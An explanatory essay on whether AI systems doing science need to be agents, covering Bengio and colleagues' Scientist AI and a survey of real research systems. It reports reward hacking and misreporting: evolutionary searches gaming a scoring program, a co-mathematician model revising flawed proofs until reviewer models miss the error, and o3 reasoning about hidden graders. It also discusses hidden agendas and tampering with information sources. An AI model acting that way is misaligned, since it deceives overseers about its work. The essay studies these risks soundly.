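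A predictor can do the second step without choosing any actions, and it would give the same estimates whatever the company did with them. Gwern's argument starts to apply when the company chooses which simulations to run. Suppose it can run 500, and one material in 1,000 is good. If it picks materials at random, it will find a good one about half the time at best. A search program can learn from early results and concentrate on a family in which one material in 50 is good. If it runs all 500 simulations on that family, it will find about ten good materials.

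So choosing what to compute makes a big difference, but the search program's choices affect only what it learns about certain materials. It may pass the causal test, since it would choose other simulations if these stopped being informative, but its goal covers as little of the world as a chess program's does. It needs no information about the company, and nothing in its search space corresponds to deceiving a chemist. Gwern's argument shows that good science involves choosing actions, but not that whatever chooses them must have goals about the world outside the laboratory.

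The dead catalyst is the kind of obstacle Gillen and Barnett describe. The right response depends on why the company wanted the catalyst. If it planned to replace the catalyst every day anyway, 40 hours is fine. A chemist who keeps that purpose in mind can use the predictor for advice and get the project past the obstacle without an artificial agent.

That slows the work, though how much depends on the field. Suppose the project involves 600 tests, each taking three days, one after another, and a chemist needs half a day to decide on each. The tests take 1,800 days and the decisions 300, so handing the decisions to a program would shorten the project by about 14%. In programming, where a test may take a minute, waiting half a day for a person would account for nearly all the time. Gwern's economic argument is therefore much stronger for software than for chemistry. The chemist could also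 save those 300 days by approving the program's first suggestion every time, but then the program would be making the decisions.

### A scientist made of theories and probabilities

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues try to design a general scientist that isn't an agent, which they call Scientist AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to pursue this approach.

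The design has two parts. A world model proposes theories that explain the observed data, and an inference machine uses the theories to give the probability of an answer to a question. The theories are statements about what causes what, in ordinary or formal language. The world model should give each theory *T* a weight that depends on how short it is and how well it predicts the data *D*:

P(*T* | *D*) ∝ 2^(−length of *T* in bits) × P(*D* | *T*)

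If two theories fit the data equally well and one takes ten more bits to write down, the longer one gets 1/1,024 of the other's weight.

Suppose the company's chemists have three theories about why the catalyst died. Its particles may have clumped together (50%), sulphur in the gas may have poisoned it (30%), or carbon may have built up on its surface (20%). They ask whether a fresh catalyst would survive if they purified the gas first. If sulphur is to blame, the chance is 90%, and otherwise it is 10%. The inference machine averages over the theories:

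0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34

A system that used only the likeliest theory would answer 10%. Bengio and colleagues consider this overconfidence a safety problem, because a theory with a 30% chance of being right may be the one that predicts an accident.

Scientist AI also differs from a language model in what it predicts. If most chemists wrote that sulphur was harmless, a language model would learn to write that too. Scientist AI should treat "a chemist wrote that sulphur is harmless" as an observation and look for its causes. The chemist may have written it because it is true, or because they work for a firm that sells unpurified gas.

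For realistic questions, no computer could add up all the possible theories, so a neural network has to approximate the answer. Bengio and colleagues would train it largely on examples generated by the world model. They compare this to Go, where the rules fit on a page but playing well takes a large network, which can practise on as many games as the computer can generate. They suggest proposing theories with GFlowNets, a method that trains a network to produce each theory with probability proportional to its weight, instead of always producing the best one.

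They expect more computing power to bring such a network closer to the single correct set of probabilities, making it both safer and more accurate. But they acknowledge that researchers have so far tried these methods only on short theories in particular fields, and nobody has shown how to scale them further. The network can also miss a good theory, and they compare its search to looking for every mountain in the world with poor eyesight and an altimeter.

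### Why it is supposed to have no goals

Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI poses the dangers they worry about only if it has intelligence, ways of acting and goals. Their proposed Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, has no goals, and can act only by giving probabilities. They say a system has a goal if it prefers one outcome to another when everything else is equal. A chess program, for example, prefers winning. A program that sorts pictures and learns only to give accurate probabilities has no preference, but it would have one if its developers counted one category double. In Scientist AI, each question has one correct probability, so the system can't favour an answer for its effects.

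This includes questions whose answers could become true because people read them. In the earlier example of a bank run, forecasts of 99% and 10% would each have been accurate once published. Bengio and colleagues would instead ask how likely a run is if nobody sees the forecast. That question has a single answer, say 15%, though the answer may stop being accurate as soon as depositors read it. A second copy of the system could estimate whether publishing the answer would do harm.

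Bengio and colleagues also say that Scientist AI has no situational awareness, partly because it keeps no memory from one question to the next. The lack of memory is weak evidence by itself. An ordinary language model can also start each conversation without memory of earlier ones, and OpenAI's o3 still reasoned about hidden graders because training had put the tendency into its weights. A better reason is that Scientist AI's training never scores an answer by what happens after somebody reads it, so it isn't rewarded for learning who is reading.

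Scientist AI's world model would still include a lot of information about AI, and about Scientist AI itself if the data describe it. But like Lewis's gods, the system could have all this knowledge without the belief "I am that system", and its design doesn't require that belief.

### How agency could return

The easiest way to turn Scientist AI into an agent is to put it in a loop like the one that ran the reservoir. Bengio and colleagues say that a user could do this. They don't think technical measures alone can prevent it, so they also call for laws and treaties.

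A less obvious problem comes from questions that contradict themselves. The probability of an answer *Y* given a premise *X* is

P(*Y* | *X*) = P(*X* and *Y*) / P(*X*)

If *X* is impossible, this is zero divided by zero, and training can't favour one answer over another. For example, the system could give any probability that a catalyst made of pure copper and containing no copper will last a year. Bengio and colleagues worry that a hidden agent could choose such answers to influence people. Their remedy for self-fulfilling forecasts, which adds the premise that nobody will see the answer, makes the problem more likely because that premise may contradict what the system has learned about its users. They suggest rejecting questions whose premises are impossible or extremely improbable.

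A theory might also contain a hidden agenda. Bengio and colleagues reply that the agenda would make the theory longer, and therefore much less probable. Carlsmith's 50 bits for pointing to a goal would be a negligible addition to an ordinary network, but under the weighting above they would make a theory about a million billion times less likely. This penalty applies to theories the network writes down, but not to an agenda in the network's own weights. For the latter, Bengio and colleagues argue that the network never has enough computing power for its predictions, so any spent on scheming would make them worse. This resembles Ricón's argument that training doesn't reward steps towards deception, and it is reasonable as long as the network only predicts.

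But a scientist also has to choose experiments. Bengio and colleagues would have the system favour those expected to reduce uncertainty most. With the three theories about the dead catalyst, suppose that each of three tests looks for one cause, and comes out positive 90% of the time if that cause is to blame and 10% of the time otherwise. The expected gain in information is

*H*(*q*) − *H*(0.1), where *H*(*q*) = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*)

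and *q* is the overall chance of a positive result.

| Test | Cause it looks for | Chance of a positive result | Expected gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine the used catalyst under a microscope | Clumping | 50% | 0.53 |
| Run a fresh catalyst on purified gas | Sulphur | 34% | 0.46 |
| Burn off any deposits and try again | Carbon | 26% | 0.36 |

The microscope test comes first. If it shows clumps, the probability of clumping rises from 50% to 90%. If it doesn't, sulphur becomes the most likely cause, at 54%. The chemists run the test, add the result to the data and ask again.

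Bengio and colleagues argue from this cycle that science may not need agentic AI. Yet the part of the system that chooses the experiments passes the causal test for agency. If the system learns that the microscope is broken and produces random images, the expected gain from using it falls to zero, and the system recommends purified gas instead. It is therefore an agent in the narrower sense, though one with a modest goal that people can replace after every experiment. Yudkowsky also singled out the choice of experiments when he explained why science was more dangerous than mathematics.

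Bengio and colleagues see some of the risk, warning that a system designing experiments might try to tamper with its sources of information. To prevent this, they would exclude such tampering from the allowed experiments, treat the AI's own computer as outside the world it reasons about, and have another copy of Scientist AI reject dangerous proposals. Chemists could also choose the tests themselves, using the system only for its probabilities. The system would then fit Ricón's 2022 description quite well, except that it would be doing only part of the science.

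The first version Bengio and colleagues plan to build is further from that description. They would fine-tune an existing language model to estimate how likely an action is to cause harm. They concede that a model trained to imitate people may have picked up something like human agency, and in the long term they want to avoid this by training from scratch. In the meantime, the model would serve as a guardrail for other AI systems, blocking an action if the risk of violating any plausible interpretation of a safety rule was too high. If the guarded system is an agent, the agent designs the catalyst and the guardrail only allows or blocks it.

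## Are the AI systems that now do science and engineering agents?

Chad, Ngo's planner and Scientist AI are imagined, but AI systems that do scientific work now exist, and they differ widely in how much they choose. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 predicts how molecules fit together, and its GraphCast predicts the weather. Its AlphaEvolve uses a language model within a search for better computer programs. In other systems, such as Google's AI co-mathematician, a language model runs much of the project. The same is true of the agents that Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, tried on unsolved problems collected by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and of the agents that researchers asked to write two machine-learning papers.

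| System | Takes in | Puts out | Who decides the next step | What it has to know about itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | The make-up of some molecules | Their likely arrangement in space | Biologists and chemists | Nothing |
| GraphCast | The weather now and six hours ago | The weather in six hours | Forecasters | Nothing |
| AlphaEvolve | A problem, a starting program and a scoring program | Programs with higher scores | A fixed rule | Nothing |
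| AI co-mathematician | A question, papers and a user's comments | A draft paper with notes | A model, within goals the user approves | Its role and its tools |
| Agents on Erdős problems | A precise conjecture | A proof or disproof | The model | How much time and money it has left |
| Agents writing papers | A research question | A conference paper | The model | The same, and how fast it works |

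### Predictors that choose nothing

AlphaFold 3 fails the causal test for agency because its predictions would stay the same whatever people did with them. GraphCast looks a little more like an agent because it runs in a loop, but nothing in the loop chooses between options. It predicts the weather six hours ahead, then starts again from that prediction, and after 40 rounds it has a ten-day forecast.

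AlphaFold also estimates how accurate each part of its prediction is. It was trained to estimate how far its own predicted structures were from measured ones, so it learned something about its own errors. This supports Ricón's reading of his Stratego example, since a system can report its own uncertainty well without any concept of what kind of system it is.

In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of Google DeepMind, presented a more powerful system called IsoDDE. It predicts how proteins and possible drugs fit together, how strongly they bind, and where on a protein a drug could attach. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI drug discovery spinoff Isomorphic Labs claims major leap*, the company says IsoDDE is twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on structures very different from those in the training data. Scientific American reports that the company is keeping the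 model proprietary and that scientists who build open tools can only guess how to match it. The lack of access also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether any part of the system chooses which drugs to try.

Predictors like these can do very useful scientific work without agency. But each covers only one field. AlphaFold, for example, can't take a question about the weather as input.

### A language model inside a fixed search

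Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) calls the system an "evolutionary coding agent". To explain how such a search works, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, use the example of a network of 50 points that should have as many links as possible but no triangles and no loops of four links. The search would go like this:

1. People write a description of the problem, a simple program that produces a network, and a scoring program that counts the links and subtracts points for triangles and four-link loops.
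2. A fixed rule picks some of the programs with the best scores so far.
3. A language model reads them and writes altered versions.
4. The scoring program runs each new version and scores the result, and the search returns to step 2.

For most of their problems, Georgiev and colleagues had the language model write programs to search for a good solution, rather than write the solution itself. Each program might run for 100 seconds and try millions of candidates. Trying a candidate takes much less computation than a request to the language model, so a single request can start a large search.

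The language model chooses how to change a program, but it doesn't decide which programs survive or what the search is for. The system as a whole has only a number as its goal, but it passes the causal test because later rounds would produce sparse networks if someone rewrote the scoring program to reward networks with few links.

AlphaEvolve works on a much wider range of problems than AlphaFold. Google DeepMind claims in *AlphaEvolve* (2026) that the system improved a program that corrects DNA sequencing errors, which cut errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. The company also claims that the system helped raise the share of power-grid problems for which a neural network finds a workable solution from 14% to over 88%, and that it proposed a circuit that Google built into its chips. Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution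 in most cases and beat it in several, but it sometimes struggled when a problem had no score that rises smoothly as solutions improve.

People have to set up each of these problems. Georgiev and colleagues say this usually took them no more than a few hours. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts work with AlphaEvolve, describes people spending many months discovering which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions. Mathematicians may need less time because they often start from a problem already stated precisely.

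How people set up a problem can matter more than the search for a solution. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) restated a problem on which AlphaEvolve had lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Their version let programs search a larger class of functions, and every method they tried then reached 0.3482 on a budget of $20. Restating the problem therefore lowered the bound about twenty times as much as AlphaEvolve's search had.

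Searches of this kind can also exploit flaws in their scoring. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, studied three similar systems on tasks that included scheduling 300 transactions efficiently. The best program scored five times as high as the comparison method by scheduling only 3 of them, which the scoring program accepted. In one run, the 69 best programs all used this trick. Cotra's Alex exploits its raters' mistakes because it understands that they are rating it. Here a language model only had to write one bad program that scored well, and the selection rule then favored programs like it. A system can therefore learn to exploit its scoring without any self-knowledge.

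### Agents that choose their own steps

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn et al., 2026) describes a system in which a mathematician discusses a question with a coordinating model and approves a list of goals. The coordinator then starts several lines of work. The model in charge of each line can search the literature, have another model write and run code, or request a proof from a stronger reasoning model. A report is finished only when all the models reviewing it approve it.

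Standard Gemini models fill all of these roles, without special training. AlphaEvolve also runs on Gemini models, so models from the same family are a component in one system and make the decisions in the other. How agentic a system is depends heavily on what people build around the model.

The mathematician Marc Lackenby used the co-mathematician on an open question about finite groups. The system produced a proof, but a reviewing model found a flaw in it. Lackenby saw that the strategy was clever and knew how to fill the gap. The system then wrote up a complete proof. Other users found the system less helpful. Zheng and colleagues say that when a model runs into a difficulty nobody planned for, its judgment is "far behind human capabilities and expectations". Occasionally, a model that can't repair an argument keeps revising it until the reviewers no longer detect the error.

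The agents in Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* worked without human help. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures still open in August 2026. For each, a model had $300 and 72 hours to write a proof or disproof that a computer could check. It could run programs, read an offline library of papers, delegate work to subagents and look up how much time and money it had left. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems, and four other models solved none. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra brought its total to five, at a cost of over $220,000. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October 2026, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs.

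These agents choose their own steps for solving problems that people chose. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their test doesn't measure the ability to find a good question, which is often the harder part of research. An agent on this test also needs very little self-knowledge. Astra used information about its own situation to pace its work, but only because a budget tool supplied it. Because of a pricing error, the tool reported that the model had spent about $160 when it had really spent $300, and the model relied on the wrong number.

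Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents a task that no program can score. They took the research questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas of language models and one about detecting when a model's data have changed. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 worth of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The agents did all the engineering, including repairing crashed machines and running hundreds of experiments. But the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both of the agents' papers, giving them 2 and 1 points out of 6.

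The agents made poor choices about the research itself. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after testing them on small datasets they had built by hand or generated. When reviewer models criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats and continued in the same direction. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had nearly all the same problems. The sample is small, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers, but they had no doubt that the papers should be rejected.

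These agents made good choices when they could soon see the results, such as how to repair a crashed machine, but bad ones when finding out could take days, such as whether an idea deserved a better test.

More self-knowledge would also have helped the agents. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, and an agent that knew how fast it worked would hardly have planned 42 hours for something it did in five. Kirgis and colleagues told the agents that reviewers would judge their papers and by what standard, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agents could have worked this out themselves. They found no significant cheating, unlike in the transaction searches, where cheating didn't require any part of the system to know about a test.

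### How much does the loop add?

Zheng and colleagues report that the co-mathematician solved 23 of 48 very hard problems in Epoch's FrontierMath Tier 4 test, or 48%. This was a record in May 2026, though newer models have since scored far higher. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it is based on, had solved 19%. Both results used an agent loop, so they don't show how much a loop adds to a model without one. Epoch's standard software lets a model run Python code, up to a limit on tokens. The co-mathematician used a larger, more expensive loop, with other tools, several lines of work, reviewers and no limit on tokens.

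More computation alone might explain much of the difference. If a model solves a share *p* of the problems in one attempt, then *k* independent attempts should solve

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

of them. For *p* = 0.19 and *k* = 3, this is 47%, almost the co-mathematician's score. But the formula assumes that all problems are equally hard and that someone recognises the right answer whenever it appears. Real attempts overlap more. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems in its web app and six in Epoch's own software, but only eight in total, where the formula predicts about eleven. Three more attempts by Gemini would therefore probably not have reached 47%. Nobody has published what it would have achieved with as much computation as the co-mathematician used.

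Some of the gain does seem to come from what the co-mathematician did. On one of Google's own test problems, about tilings, it turned the central difficulty into a logic puzzle and, after several adaptations, used an existing program to solve it. Gemini alone could also run code, but it tried to solve the problem by pure theory, which was much harder.

The effects of computation and choice are easier to separate in evolutionary searches. Oved and colleagues compared these searches with independent sampling, in which a model writes thousands of programs without seeing earlier results and a scoring program picks the best. Researchers usually allow both methods the same number of programs. But an evolutionary search includes earlier programs in its requests to the model, so each new program takes about six times as many tokens. When they gave both methods the same number of tokens and removed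 the programs that cheated, evolutionary search did better by at most 5%, or no better, in 12 of 15 comparisons.

In the other three, evolutionary search won by 23 to 28%. All three involved a geometry problem: placing points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues explain that a good solution to this problem can be improved many times, so building on earlier results helps. The evolutionary searches were still improving when the comparison ended, so their real advantage may be larger.

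Gideoni and colleagues found something similar when they gave each method the same budget on nine mathematical problems. Independent sampling matched or beat an evolutionary system on four of them. A method that showed the model a random selection of earlier working programs, without favouring the best, matched or beat the evolutionary system on six.

Choosing the next trial based on the results of earlier ones therefore helps a lot on some problems and hardly at all on others. It helped in the invented catalyst search because the promising materials all belonged to one family.

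A more elaborate agent isn't necessarily better either. Adamczewski and Bloom cite an earlier test on conjectures about number sequences, in which adding subordinate agents, memory and a library of papers made no difference to accuracy. The simpler agent still had a basic loop, so the result doesn't show what the loop contributes.

To find out whether choosing its own steps helps a model solve problems, researchers could run the same model in three ways, with the same number of tokens each time. The model could make separate attempts, follow a fixed sequence of tool calls, or choose each step itself. If it solved more problems by choosing its steps than by following the fixed sequence, the difference would be due to the choices.

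### Why the record favours agents

The systems that can take on the widest range of scientific work are agents, but developers have put most of their money and effort into agents. The success of agents doesn't show that another design, such as Scientist AI, would have failed with the same support. The public record is also incomplete. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that the most impressive results in mathematics have come from inside AI companies, which have disclosed little about how they got them.

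AlphaEvolve is the closest existing match for the system Ricón imagined in 2022. It works on problems from many fields, most of its decisions follow a fixed rule, and its task doesn't require self-knowledge. But people supply much of the judgment when they state the problem and write the scoring program. The Gemini models inside it were also trained with reinforcement learning, so its results don't show what a model trained only on text prediction could do. Its predecessor, FunSearch, found new mathematical results with smaller models, but it needed millions of attempts where AlphaEvolve needs thousands. A large search can apparently make up for a weaker model, at least when scoring is quick.

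The rejected papers don't count in favour of a system without agency. The human authors answered the same questions by deciding, over several months, what to try and what to give up. The agents failed mainly at those decisions. This supports Gwern's view that research consists largely of choosing actions, though, as with the catalyst, a person could make those choices.
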